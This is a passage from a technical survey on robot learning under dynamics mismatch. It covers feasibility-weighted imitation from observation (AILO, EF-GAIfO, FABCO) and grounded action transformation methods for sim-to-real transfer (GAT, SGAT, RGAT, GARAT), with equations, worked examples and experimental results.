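But if the learner can't make the demonstrated transitions, the logarithm is $-\infty$ whatever the advisor does. AILO replaces it with a score that declines gradually. It takes a network $\tilde h$ with fixed random weights and trains a second network $h$ to reproduce its output on the demonstrated transitions. The score is

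$$r(s,s')=\exp\big(-\lambda\,\|h(s,s')-\tilde h(s,s')\|^2\big)$$

Here $\lambda$ is a positive constant. The two networks agree on transitions like those in the demonstration, so the score there is close to 1. They disagree more on unfamiliar transitions, so a transition close to the demonstrated ones scores higher than one far from them.

The advisor can't do the task alone. On the grid where only the demonstrator can move diagonally, the advisor steps right or up from a demonstrated cell into one that the demonstration never visited, where the advisor has no training. AILO therefore trains the learner separately, by adversarial imitation, to take the advisor's actions in demonstrated states and to return to those states when it leaves them. The learner did better than the advisor in all nine tests that compared the two, on HalfCheetah, Walker and Hopper. On the Walker with doubled mass,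 for example, the advisor reached 7% of the demonstrator's return and the learner reached 50%.

This only partly removes the original difficulty. AILO's target combines the advisor's actions with the demonstrator's distribution of states, and the learner may be unable to spend all its time in those states. On the grid, the demonstrator skipped about half the cells on the learner's path.

The main tests used five simulated bodies, and the learner had double the demonstrator's mass, double its joint friction or half its gravity. The demonstrations had 50 transitions, or 1,000 for Humanoid. One of the comparison methods, VAIL, matches single states and limits how much information its discriminator can use, which should keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate. The table gives returns as a percentage of the demonstrator's, averaged over the five bodies. The last column is for learners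 trained on the true reward.

| Learner's change | GAIfO | VAIL | I2L | AILO | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled mass | 33 | 39 | 47 | 49 | 71 |
| Doubled friction | 47 | 60 | 54 | 67 | 90 |
| Halved gravity | 46 | 41 | 50 | 51 | 73 |
| All fifteen tests | 42 | 47 | 51 | 56 | 78 |

Both surrogate methods did better than GAIfO on average, but GAIfO had the highest score in three of the fifteen tests, including the Ant with doubled mass. AILO's lead over I2L is small under doubled mass and halved gravity. Its overall lead comes mostly from the Humanoid with doubled friction, where AILO reached 78% and I2L 33%.

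On the half-gravity Ant, none of the imitation methods exceeded 13% of the demonstrator's return, while a learner given the true reward reached 75%. Perhaps the gait that works at half gravity looks quite different from the demonstrated one, in which case staying close to the demonstration is the wrong aim.

### Giving infeasible demonstrations less weight

If the learner can already reproduce some of the demonstrations, the task is to find them, and no surrogate is needed. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, define a transition as feasible if some action $a$ gives it a nonzero probability, $P_L(s'\mid s,a)>0$. Applying this definition strictly would discard a demonstration that the learner misses by a millimetre, so they use a graded score. An inverse dynamics model, trained on the learner's random movements, predicts actions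 for following the demonstration. The further the resulting path is from the demonstrated one, the lower the score.

This score depends on an accurate inverse model, which random movements may not provide. Cao, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Feasibility to Imitate Demonstrators with Different Dynamics*, replaced the model with a search by reinforcement learning. They built a special training problem, a feasibility MDP. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal description of a task by its states, actions, dynamics, rewards and starting states.) The learner starts where a demonstration starts, moves under its own dynamics, and at each step loses reward equal to its distance from the demonstrated state at that moment. Once training has found a good policy for this problem, demonstration $\xi$ receives the weight

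$$w(\xi)=\exp\left(\frac{-\sum_t\gamma_f^t\,\|s_t-s_t^d\|-C}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $s_t$ is the learner's state, $s_t^d$ the demonstrated one, and $\gamma_f$ a discount factor. $C$ is usually the highest total reward over all the demonstrations, so the easiest one to follow has a weight of 1. $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. GAIfO then trains on the demonstrated transitions, drawing each with a probability proportional to its demonstration's weight.

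Suppose the weak cart has one demonstration that ends at 0.3 and another that ends at 0.5. It can match the first, which gets a weight of 1, but misses the second by 0.125. If only that final distance counts, the second gets a weight of 0.29 with $\sigma=0.1$ and 0.002 with $\sigma=0.02$. Choosing $\sigma$ therefore means deciding how large a miss to tolerate. Because the weights are relative, the demonstration closest to feasible gets a weight of 1 even if the learner can't reproduce any of them.

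A simpler version would place the learner in each demonstrated state and test only the next step. Cao and colleagues rejected it because the learner might not be able to reach some of those states. Their version gives each demonstration a single weight, so an impossible move in the middle also lowers the weight of the useful parts around it. The discount keeps early errors from dominating everything that follows, but it also makes late impossible moves count for too little. With $\gamma_f=0.99$, an impossible move at step 500 counts for less than 1% of what it would at the start.

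Cao and colleagues tested this with demonstrations mostly from bodies very different from the learner's. On Hopper, for example, 100 demonstrations came from the two more similar environments and 1,000 from the two less similar ones. They chose these proportions so that imitating everything would not produce an optimal policy. The new weighting had the highest average return on all four simulated bodies, though its advantage over Cao and Sadigh's score could be due to chance on Swimmer and HalfCheetah ($p=0.12$ and $0.19$).

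SAIL did worse than GAIL in these tests, despite its good results on altered Ants and Swimmers. Cao and colleagues attribute this to SAIL following the demonstrated states more strictly, including those the learner cannot reach. Matching states closely apparently hurts performance when most of the demonstrations are unsuitable.

They also had a real Franka Panda arm place a book on a shelf without hitting the books already there. The learner could use only three joints, which confined it to a plane. Of the 48 demonstrations, 43 used all seven joints, and some of those went around the books in a way the learner couldn't copy. The other five came from the three-joint arm itself, so part of the problem was finding those five. Over 100 trials, the feasibility weights led to a higher success rate than the other methods.

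Even a feasible demonstration may be a bad one to copy. If the demonstrator is more restricted than the learner, the learner can copy the demonstration perfectly and still do the task less well than it could. Cao and colleagues leave this problem open.

### EF-GAIfO: estimating feasibility during training

*Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, from October 2026, avoids the separate search. Its method, EF-GAIfO, assesses each demonstrated transition by how closely it resembles the learner's past experience.

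A network $R$ compresses each of the learner's transitions $z=(s_0,s_1)$ into a short code and then tries to reconstruct it. It becomes accurate on the kinds of transition the learner makes and usually stays inaccurate on others. For a demonstrated transition, the reconstruction error is

$$e(z)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d=1}^{n}\max_{h\in\{0,1\}}\big(s_{h,d}-\hat s_{h,d}\big)^2$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables and $\hat s$ is the reconstruction. Taking the larger of the two errors for each variable means that one badly reconstructed state is enough to make the transition look infeasible. Two thresholds turn the error into a weight between 0 and 1:

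$$w(z)=\mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{high}}-e(z)}{\tau_{\text{high}}-\tau_{\text{low}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The weight is 1 for errors below $\tau_{\text{low}}$, 0 for errors above $\tau_{\text{high}}$, and declines in a straight line between them. The discriminator then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}\big[w(z)\log D(z)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}\big[\log(1-D(z))\big]$$

For a given policy, the best discriminator is $w\rho_E/(w\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. If the learner makes a transition as often as the demonstrator does, it receives a reward of 0.69 when $w=1$ and 0.18 when $w=0.2$. The learner therefore gets less reward for imitating transitions that look infeasible. Each transition has its own weight, so the learner can still use the rest of a demonstration that contains an impossible move.

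In the first test, a point had to travel 8 metres within 30 steps, and the run ended if it exceeded its speed limit. In the mixed-speed version, half of the 20 demonstrations were slow enough for the point to follow and half were too fast. EF-GAIfO succeeded in 90% of trials and GAIfO in 15%. In a second version, with five different paths, two of them feasible, the success rates were 100% and 50%.

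Each percentage covers 200 trials, ten for each of 20 trained policies. In the mixed-speed version, the reported spreads match what we would expect if each policy either always succeeded or always failed, with 18 of 20 policies succeeding for EF-GAIfO and three of 20 for GAIfO. The effective sample size is therefore closer to 20 than to 200, but the difference between the two methods is still large.

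In the second test, a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with a gripper, had to walk about two metres to an object and pick it up. People recorded 30 demonstrations with a handheld device and deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts that the robot might be unable to copy. A separate, already trained policy controlled the legs, so the new policy only had to choose the walking speed, turning, tilt and gripper commands.

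| Successes in ten trials on the real Go2 | First target | Second target | Third target | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-GAIfO | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| GAIfO | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| WGAIfO | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

WGAIfO also weights the demonstrations, but with a method designed to find imperfect demonstrations rather than infeasible ones. In simulation, WGAIfO sometimes tilted the robot so steeply that the gripper hit the ground and couldn't close. GAIfO's policies often misaligned the gripper with the object. EF-GAIfO succeeded in 30 of 40 trials, and each of the others succeeded in six. Even with only ten trials per target, that difference is hard to explain by luck in the trials. It is less clear how much EF-GAIfO would help with ordinary demonstrations, which might contain fewer extreme movements.

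### Helping the demonstrator avoid infeasible moves

If the demonstrator is still available, recording better demonstrations may be easier than repairing the old ones. *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback*, from February 2026, describes a handheld device that warns people when their movements don't suit the robot. The method, FABCO, first has the robot follow random paths through its workspace. It uses a log of these movements to learn an inverse dynamics model and a forward model, which predicts the next pose from the current pose and an action.

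For each demonstrated step, the inverse model proposes an action and the forward model predicts where it would lead. The predicted pose $\tilde p$ and the demonstrated pose $p$ give a feasibility score,

$$f_t=\frac{1}{6}\sum_{d=1}^{6}\exp\left(-\frac{|\tilde p_{t+1,d}-p_{t+1,d}|}{\sigma_f}\right)$$

averaged over three coordinates of position and three of orientation. The device vibrates during the movement if the score drops too low. Afterwards, a screen shows the path in colours that indicate where it was infeasible. FABCO then clones the inferred actions, leaving out steps that score below 0.7 and whole demonstrations with ten or more such steps in a row.

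Fifteen people demonstrated two tasks, first without feedback and then with one of three kinds of feedback. The comparison method was BCO, which doesn't check feasibility.

| Robot's success rate | Inserting a peg | Tracing a circle |
|---|---|---|
| BCO, no feedback | 0% | 26.7% |
| FABCO, screen only | 78% | 60% |
| FABCO, vibration only | 66% | 80% |
| FABCO, both | 90% | 88% |

Everyone demonstrated without feedback first, so some of the improvement may come from practice. BCO also didn't filter out infeasible steps, but that can't explain much of the difference, because a policy trained without the filter on the full set of demonstrations recorded under both kinds of feedback still succeeded 88% of the time on each task. The filter mattered when the policy learned only from the first half of those demonstrations, raising success from 32% to 76% on the peg and from 36% to 64% on the circle.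 This is consistent with people still learning to avoid infeasible moves, though the smaller amount of data may also have contributed.

More feasible demonstrations didn't always produce a better policy. On the peg task, vibration alone led to the most feasible demonstrations, but people's movements also varied more, and the robot succeeded less often than with the other kinds of feedback. The feedback showed only where the problem was, so people had to work out how to correct the movement themselves. The robot may also need to run for a long time before its dynamics models are accurate enough for useful warnings.

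### Infeasible or merely unexplored?

All of these methods estimate what the learner can do from what it has done so far. A demonstration of galloping may therefore look infeasible for an Ant that hasn't learned to gallop yet.

EF-GAIfO is particularly prone to this error because the error can reinforce itself. A transition missing from the learner's experience gets a low weight, which gives the learner little reason to try it, so it stays missing. The feasibility MDP is less prone to it in principle, because it rewards the learner for getting closer to every demonstration, including those that look impossible. Failure after a deliberate search is stronger evidence that the learner can't make a move than a lack of experience is. But Cao and colleagues' search took about 500,000 steps on the simulated bodies, less than 1% of the 70 million they used for the imitation itself. Such a short search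 adds little computation but may not be long enough to discover a difficult movement.

EF-GAIfO loosens the thresholds during training. It sets them from percentiles of the reconstruction errors across the demonstrations and gradually raises the percentile. At first, only transitions close to the learner's experience carry much weight. Imitating these broadens the learner's experience, which brings more transitions close to it. In the mixed-speed test, the average weight of feasible transitions rose from 0.14 after 100 rounds of training to 0.92 after 3,000.

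The average weight of infeasible transitions also rose, from 0.02 to 0.14. This was harmless there, but basing the threshold on a percentile is risky because it admits a certain share of the demonstrations whether or not the learner can reproduce them. The learner will imitate impossible moves if only a tenth of the transitions are feasible and the percentile rises far beyond that, and it will ignore moves it could have learned if the percentile stops too early. The schedule therefore relies on a guess about how much of the data is feasible, which the method was supposed to find out.

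The published experiments don't test this part of the method very hard. The point can choose any velocity within its limits at any time, and the Go2 could already walk before training began. Neither had to discover a skill like a backflip, which small extensions of standing or walking may never produce. A harder test would include one move that is feasible but difficult to find and one that is impossible, and check whether the weights separate them.

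EF-GAIfO also ignores the surroundings when it estimates feasibility. According to its paper, terrain, obstacles, object positions and contact can all determine whether a move is possible. If a robot has often lowered its gripper to the floor, the method will give that movement a high weight even in a demonstration where a box is in the way. The proposed extension adds camera or depth images to the estimate, so that the same movement can be rated feasible in one place and infeasible in another.

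## Correcting a simulator by changing its actions: grounded action transformation

A learner that practises in an inaccurate simulator will misjudge what its own body can do. Optimization can make this worse because it favours any move that scores well, including moves that exploit the simulator's flaws. Farchy, Barrett and colleagues (2013) encountered this problem with the NAO humanoid robot in *Humanoid Robots Learning to Walk Faster*. Their simulator had no joint friction and almost no limit on torque, so optimization produced joint movements too fast for the real robot.

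### Grounded simulation learning

Farchy and colleagues' remedy was to ground the simulator, which means altering it with data from the robot. Their procedure, grounded simulation learning, is a loop:

1. Run the current policy on the robot and record its states and actions.
2. Adjust the simulator until its transitions under this policy resemble the recorded ones.
3. Improve the policy in the adjusted simulator.
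4. Test the most promising candidates on the robot and keep the best.
5. Start again with the new policy, and stop when the robot no longer improves.

The loop has to return to step 1 because the recording covers only the states that the old policy visited. A faster walk swings the legs further and moves the joints at speeds that the first recording doesn't contain. The correction has to extrapolate there, and further optimization will tend to exploit its mistakes. Hanna, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Grounded action transformation for sim-to-real reinforcement learning*, only need the simulator to be accurate enough around the current policy to find the next improvement.

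After four rounds, Farchy and colleagues' NAO walked more than 25% faster. However, its initial walk was slow, at 11.9 cm/s, and a person chose which walk parameters to focus on in each round. The method also assumed that simulated joints reach their commanded angles instantly.

### Replacing the action

Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, removed both the human guidance and that assumption. Their method, GAT, leaves the simulator's code alone and changes the actions that go into it. It needs a forward model $f$ of the robot and an inverse dynamics model $f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}$ of the simulator. The forward model learns from the robot's log and the inverse model from a log of the same policy in the simulator. Together they give the action transformation

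$$g(s,a)=\alpha\,f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}\big(s,f(s,a)\big)+(1-\alpha)\,a$$

When the policy chooses $a$ in the simulator, $f$ predicts where $a$ would take the real robot, and the inverse model finds a simulated action that leads to the same place. The simulator executes that action instead, so the policy's choice of $a$ has roughly the effect it would have in reality. After training, the policy runs on the robot without $g$.

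Errors in both models can make the replaced actions jerky, and the smoothing parameter $\alpha$ is meant to reduce this. Setting $\alpha=0$ leaves the simulator unchanged, and $\alpha=1$ applies the full correction. For walking, Hanna and Stone used the highest $\alpha$ at which the original walk stayed stable in the simulator.

Their models are small neural networks. Each takes the last five joint positions and the last four commands as its estimate of the state. This history lets the models account for speed and delayed responses, which can't be inferred from a single position and command.

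GAT trains in the simulator rather than directly on $f$ because $f$ predicts only how the joints move. It relies on the simulator's physics to predict whether the robot travels forward or falls over.

System identification corrects the simulator's parameters instead of the actions. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) presents GAT as the option for simulators whose internal parameters are hard to modify. Even where a user can modify them, finding values that reproduce the robot's behaviour may take a lot of work, whereas GAT only has to fit two models to logged data. Hanna and colleagues concede that when the simulator exposes its parameters, identifying their true values may make transfer more reliable.

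### The cart in a grounded simulator

Suppose the real cart has a mass of 2 and the simulated one a mass of 1. A force $a$ moves the real cart $a/4$ in one second, and the simulated cart needs only a force of $a/2$ to move the same distance. Full correction therefore halves every action. With $\alpha=0.8$, the simulator receives

$$g(s,a)=0.8\times 0.5a+0.2a=0.6a$$

Suppose the policy trains until the simulated cart moves 0.5 in one second, and then drives the real cart:

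| $\alpha$ | Force the simulator receives | Force the policy learns | Distance on the real cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $a$ | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | $0.6a$ | 1.67 | 0.42 |
| 1 | $0.5a$ | 2 | 0.5 |

GAT weakens the simulated action so that the policy learns to push harder. At $\alpha=0.8$, it removes two thirds of the error. Repeating the loop won't remove the rest, because each pass uses the same blend.

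Suppose the real motor can deliver a force of at most 1.5. If the log contains commands above this limit, $f$ can learn it, and the grounded simulator will reproduce it. Training then favours a policy that allows for the weak motor, perhaps by starting earlier. If the log contains only small commands, $f$ will probably extrapolate in a straight line, and the policy will learn to depend on a force the motor can't deliver.

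### What the method assumes

GAT requires the simulator and the robot to have the same state and action variables and differ only in their dynamics. It can't relate a human arm to a robot arm, for example.

The simulator must also be able to produce the real next state. For each state $s$ and action $a$ that comes up in training, there has to be some simulated action $\hat a$ with

$$f_{\text{sim}}(s,\hat a)=f(s,a)$$

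This fails if the simulated body is weaker than the real one. It can also fail during contact, as Hanna and Stone acknowledge, because outside forces then resist the robot's actions. For instance, if a simulated floor is too slippery, no ankle command may make the foot grip as it does in reality.

Finally, the real dynamics have to be nearly deterministic, because $f$ returns a single prediction. If the cart's wheels slip in half its runs, a model that minimizes squared error predicts the average movement. GAT will then treat the cart as heavy, and the policy will learn to double its force, which doesn't prevent the slipping.

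Hanna and colleagues saw a related failure when they put foam under the turf that a NAO walked on. After one round of GAT, the robot fell in six of ten trials. After two rounds, it walked faster but fell in all ten. The robot had also always fallen with the original walk, so GAT didn't create the problem, but it optimized for speed without accounting for the uneven ground. Their stochastic version of GAT instead samples from a range of possible next states.

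Hanna and colleagues expect GAT to work best where physics determines the dynamics and actions have direct effects, and less well where the dynamics depend on human behaviour. *Joint-Local Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer in Multi-Agent Traffic Control* (2025) adapts GAT to traffic signals, although real traffic depends partly on how people drive.

### From one simulator to another

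Hanna and Stone first tested GAT with a second simulator, Gazebo, in place of the robot. They trained the policy in SimSpark, which is faster but less realistic. Joints reach their commanded angles almost instantly in SimSpark but lag behind in Gazebo.

The policy was a walking program from the University of New South Wales, with 15 adjustable parameters such as step height. Several finalists in the RoboCup robot football competition had used it. In each generation, an optimizer called CMA-ES tried 150 sets of parameters, simulated each 20 times, and moved its search towards the best. Ten generations required 30,000 simulated walks.

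GAT fitted its models to 50 walks from each simulator. One comparison method used SimSpark unchanged, and another added random noise to the actions, which favours walks that tolerate disturbances. Each method had ten trials.

| Method | Trials that found a better stable walk | Average increase in speed | Average generation of the best walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grounding | 3 | 11.1% | 1.3 |
| Action noise | 5 | 18.9% | 6.6 |
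| GAT | 9 | 22.5% | 2.7 |

The averages seem to leave out the failed trials, since the generation figures are consistent with averages over three, five and nine trials. If a failure counts as no improvement, the average increases are about 3%, 9% and 20%. GAT's advantage over no grounding is hard to attribute to chance. Its nine successes against the noise method's five could still be chance, with only ten trials each, and the noise method also had no Gazebo data to learn from.

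GAT usually found its best walk in the first few generations. Hanna and Stone attribute this to the correction becoming less accurate as the policy moves away from the one that supplied the data, so that later generations fit the simulator's remaining errors. This loss of accuracy is the practical reason for regrounding.

### The NAO's walk

On the real NAO, Hanna and Stone started from the same walking program. They set its requested speed to 75% of the maximum, the fastest setting they found reliably stable, and the robot walked at 19.52 cm/s. They recorded 15 walks of up to four metres, with a five-minute pause after every five to keep the motors cool. After 30,000 simulated walks, they tested the best policy from each of the ten generations five times on the robot. The first round took 65 real walks, or about 20 minutes of walking, compared with up to 60 hours in the simulator.

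| Policy | Speed (cm/s) | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Original walk | 19.52 | |
| GAT with SimSpark, one round | 26.27 | 34.58% |
| GAT with SimSpark, two rounds | 27.97 | 43.27% |
| GAT with Gazebo, one round | 26.89 | 37.76% |

The second round used 15 recordings of the improved walk and another ten generations. If Hanna and Stone tested its candidates the same way as in the first round, the two rounds took about 130 real walks, which is very few for a two-legged robot. The result was the fastest stable NAO walk they knew of.

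The 43% figure depends on the choice of baseline, however. With the requested speed set to its maximum, the original program averaged 24.3 cm/s over five stable walks. GAT's final walk was only 15% faster than that, which is still a decent gain over a program that experts had tuned for competition.

The experiment also doesn't show how much of the gain came from grounding, because Hanna and Stone report no robot results for walks trained in an unmodified simulator. It also doesn't show whether the second round helped because of the new recordings or the extra optimization.

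Hanna and colleagues later ran a test on the NAO that included the missing comparison with learning in the unmodified simulator. They used a much simpler policy, which at first did not move the robot because its feet never overcame the carpet's friction. GAT used ten trajectories recorded on the robot to ground SimSpark. Over five trials, policies learned in the grounded simulator moved the robot 4.95 cm on average, and those learned in the unmodified one moved it 1.3 cm. Grounding helped in all five trials, while two of the ungrounded trials found no improvement. The distances are tiny, but they are better evidence for grounding than the 43% is.

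The real robot's ankle oscillated around its commanded angle, while the ankle in the unmodified simulator stayed still. The grounded simulator reproduced some of this oscillation, and Hanna and colleagues think this is why policies learned in it lifted the feet enough to walk.

### Correcting actions on the robot instead

Christiano, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model*, put the correction on the robot and left the simulator as it was. Their method has three steps, which it repeats throughout the run:

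1. The policy from the simulator proposes an action.
2. The simulator predicts the next state that this action would produce.
3. An inverse dynamics model of the real robot, $\phi$, finds the real action that comes closest to producing it.

Leaving out the recent history that the policy and $\phi$ also receive, the action on the robot is

$$a_{\text{real}}=\phi\big(s,\,T_{\text{sim}}(s,\pi_{\text{sim}}(s))\big)$$

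where $T_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulator's prediction. If the policy proposes a force of 1, the simulator predicts a movement of 0.5, and $\phi$ returns a force of 2.

| | GAT | Christiano and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Forward model | Learned from the robot | The simulator itself |
| Inverse model | Learned from the simulator | Learned from the robot |
| When the correction applies | During training | During each run on the robot |
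| Effect on the cart | Halves the simulated force | Doubles the real force |
| The policy | Retrained | Unchanged |

With a strong motor, the two methods produce the same motion. With a force limit of 1.5, the correction on the robot can only apply full force, and the robot falls behind the simulated motion because the policy was trained without the limit. The method of Christiano and colleagues requires the real robot to be able to reproduce the simulated transition, whereas GAT requires the simulator to be able to reproduce the real one.

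With run-time correction, one inverse model can serve many policies without retraining them. But the simulator has to be available during the run and start each prediction from the robot's current state. Data for $\phi$ also have to come from the robot, where they are hard to collect. Christiano and colleagues collect the data by running the corrected policy with occasional random actions, so that they stay near the motions the task requires.

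On simulated robots with moderate motor noise, $\phi$ with a short history as input needed 28,000 to 31,000 samples for the hopper and 16,000 to 19,000 for the humanoid to reach three quarters of the original policy's performance. Learning from scratch took about one million samples for the hopper and 70 million for the humanoid. Without the history, $\phi$ needed 48,000 to 77,000 samples for the hopper, presumably because past motion helps reveal what the noise is doing.

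The improvement was much smaller in the only test on a real robot, in which a Fetch arm swung back and forth while a bungee cord pulled on it. With the method, the arm deviated from the simulated path by 3.72% on average, compared with 4.49% for an ordinary feedback controller that aimed for the same simulated states.

*TAM* (Son, Shkurti and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to motor torques, a thousand times a second. An ideal model of the robot computes the acceleration that each commanded torque $\tau^0$ should produce. During training, an inverse model then computes the torque needed to produce that acceleration on a simulated robot with altered friction, mass or payload. A network learns to predict the difference between the two torques from up to 12 seconds of the robot's own motion. Because the network is trained in simulation, it needs no training data from the real robot.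 The same network can correct policies of quite different kinds.

Son and colleagues tested the correction on a real Panda arm. It raised success at pushing a box from 10 to 16 of 21 trials, though that difference could be chance, and at flipping a cube from 25 to 36 of 50. When the arm balanced a ball on a plate, it reached 13.6 goals in 15 seconds with the correction and 8.8 without. Continuously re-estimating the robot's parameters instead did about as well on the ball task, with 13.1 goals, but flipped the cube in only 17 of 50 trials, which is worse than no correction.

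### Transfer of a policy, imitation of a robot

Hanna and Stone used GAT for transfer rather than imitation, since the NAO robot had no demonstrator. Their reward was walking speed, and GAT helped move the trained policy from the simulator to the robot. The reward could instead be closeness to a recorded human motion, as in ASAP, where a learned action correction helped a humanoid copy athletes. The policy would then be an imitator, but the grounding step wouldn't depend on the choice of reward.

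Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020) showed in *An Imitation from Observation Approach to Transfer Learning with Dynamics Mismatch* that the grounding step is itself a kind of imitation. They hold the robot's policy fixed and treat the action transformation as a second policy. Its state is the pair $x=(s,a)$, and its action is the replacement $\tilde a$ that goes into the simulator. The real robot's recordings $x_0,x_1,\dots$ contain no $\tilde a$, because the robot never executed a simulated action, so they are state-only demonstrations, with the real robot as the demonstrator and the simulated robot as the learner. GAT fills in the missing actions with an inverse dynamics model, much as BCO does.

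If the transformation chooses $\tilde a$ with probability $g(\tilde a\mid s,a)$, the policy experiences the dynamics

$$P_g(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{\tilde a}P_{\text{sim}}(s'\mid s,\tilde a)\,g(\tilde a\mid s,a)$$

Desai and colleagues prove that if $P_g$ equals the real dynamics everywhere, a policy that is optimal in the grounded simulator is also optimal on the robot. A few dozen recorded walks can't make $P_g$ that accurate. Learning the correction is equivalent to imitating state-only demonstrations, so other methods for that problem can also learn it. They therefore replaced GAT's two models with an adversarial method based on GAIfO.

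## Learning the action correction by reinforcement and by imitation

Grounded action transformation (GAT) has trouble when the real outcome is random, and errors in its forward model carry over into its inverse model. In 2020, several of GAT's developers published SGAT, RGAT and GARAT, three other ways to learn the correction. ASAP later applied a similar idea to humanoid robots that copy people.

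### SGAT: sampling from the possible outcomes

Suppose a robot can take a shortcut along a ledge or a safe detour. The detour always earns a reward of 0.5. In 80% of attempts the shortcut earns 1, but in the other 20% the robot falls and loses 10, so the average is -1.2. If GAT's forward model predicts only the most likely outcome, the shortcut always succeeds in the grounded simulator, and the policy learns to take it.

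Desai, Karnan and colleagues (2020), in *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, made the forward model predict a distribution instead. Each time the policy chooses an action, their method, SGAT, draws one possible next state and finds the simulated action that leads there:

$$s'\sim\mathcal N\big(\mu(s,a),\sigma^2(s,a)\big),\qquad \tilde a=f_{\text{sim}}^{-1}(s,s')$$

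A neural network outputs the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ for each state variable. Apart from a constant, its training loss for one variable is

$$\log\sigma+\frac{(s'-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The first term discourages the network from overestimating the randomness, and the second penalizes it for missing the recorded outcome by much more than $\sigma$. With a suitable distribution, the shortcut would fail in about 20% of simulated attempts, so the policy would learn to take the detour.

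A normal distribution is a poor fit when the outcomes fall into separate groups. If a cart's wheels slip in half its runs, it moves either 0 or 0.5. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.25, so it often predicts movements that never happen, including backward movement in 16% of samples. Desai and colleagues suggest a mixture of several distributions for such cases. SGAT also assumes that the simulator is deterministic.

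The first test of SGAT used a grid where an agent has to walk around a cliff. In the target environment, each step had some chance of going in a random direction. GAT's agent always took the shortest path along the edge, while SGAT's agent had a higher average return at every noise level except the two extremes, where the methods tied. SGAT also did better on a simulated pendulum and on HalfCheetah when the target was very noisy. Adding a fixed amount of noise to the actions during training worked only when that amount suited the target, whereas SGAT estimates the noise from target data.

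When the NAO robot walked over foam, it fell in all ten trials with GAT's second walk but in only one with SGAT's, which was almost as fast (18.0 against 18.5 cm/s). The robot took shorter steps with SGAT's walk and leaned forward with GAT's. Chance in the trials can't plausibly explain the difference in falls, but each method contributed only one walk per round, and another training run might have found a better or worse one. On flat ground the two methods produced very similar walks. Desai and colleagues therefore recommend SGAT as the default, since people rarely know in advance how random the target will be.

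### RGAT: one network instead of two

Another weakness of GAT is that it alters actions that need no correction. If the source and target are identical, the transformation should leave every action unchanged. *Reinforced Grounded Action Transformation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* reports this test on a pendulum, where GAT's transformed actions scattered widely around the originals. The paper proposes that this happens because the inverse model takes the forward model's inaccurate predictions as input and adds errors of its own.

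RGAT drops the inverse model and trains a single network by reinforcement learning. The network receives the state and the policy's action, and outputs a change $\Delta a$ to that action. Its reward is

$$r=-\|f(s,a)-s'\|^2$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the forward model's prediction for the real robot and $s'$ is the state that the simulator reaches after executing $a+\Delta a$. If the real cart has twice the simulated mass, a force of 1 should move it 0.25. Without a correction, the simulated cart moves 0.5 and the reward is -0.0625. With $\Delta a=-0.5$ it moves 0.25 and the reward rises to 0.

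Predicting the change makes learning easier when the simulator is nearly right, because most correct outputs are then close to zero. Reinforcement learning can also trade a slightly worse match now for better matches later in the run. But the target still comes from the forward model, which has the same errors and still predicts a single outcome. RGAT alone is therefore unlikely to solve the foam problem.

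The published comparison used modified MuJoCo environments in place of a robot, with 50 target trajectories for each round of grounding and ten training runs per method:

| Target environment | Policy network | GAT | RGAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much heavier pendulum | 4 hidden units | Did well | Did well |
| Much heavier pendulum | Two layers of 64 | Failed to transfer | Close to optimal |
| HalfCheetah, torso 15% heavier | Two layers of 64 | Reached the optimum, but more slowly | Reached the optimum |
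| Hopper, torso 27% heavier | Two layers of 64 | Barely improved | Reached the optimum in three rounds |

The optimum here is the return of a policy trained directly in the target for up to ten million steps. The two pendulum rows suggest that policy size matters. GAT had succeeded on the NAO using a walking program with only about 15 adjustable parameters. A large neural network has many more ways to exploit an inaccurate correction, which may explain why GAT's errors hurt performance so much more here.

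RGAT has settings of its own, including a limit on how much the correction can change within one round. The policy often failed to learn when the correction changed too much, so the experiments allowed only very small updates.

### GARAT: imitating the target's transitions

GARAT does without a forward model, so it can in principle avoid both problems. It is the adversarial method that Desai and colleagues based on their view of grounding as imitation, with the real robot as the demonstrator and the simulated one as the learner. GARAT trains the action transformation with a discriminator that receives a state, the action that the robot's policy chose, and the next state:

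$$\min_g\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}[\log D(s,a,s')]+\mathbb{E}_{\rho_g}[\log(1-D(s,a,s'))]$$

Here $\rho_t$ and $\rho_g$ are the visitation distributions of the same policy in the target and in the grounded simulator, and $D$ is close to 1 for target data. The discriminator takes $a$ as input but not the replacement action $\tilde a$. The transformation can therefore output any $\tilde a$ whose effect in the simulator resembles the effect of $a$ in the target.

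GARAT first records the current policy running in the target environment. It then runs the same policy repeatedly in the grounded simulator. After each run, it updates the discriminator and uses reinforcement learning to train the transformation with the reward $-\log(1-D)$. Once the transformation is good enough, GARAT holds it fixed and trains the robot's policy on the original task.

Because the objective compares distributions, the transformation can be random. If the real cart slips half the time, the transformation can replace the action with zero force in half the simulated runs, and the discriminator will eventually penalize any other proportion.

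In theory, matching the distributions also matches the dynamics. For a fixed policy, only one set of dynamics can produce a given distribution over $(s,a,s')$, because the dynamics are a quotient of that distribution:

$$P_g(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\rho_g(s,a,s')}{\sum_{\bar s}\rho_g(s,a,\bar s)}$$

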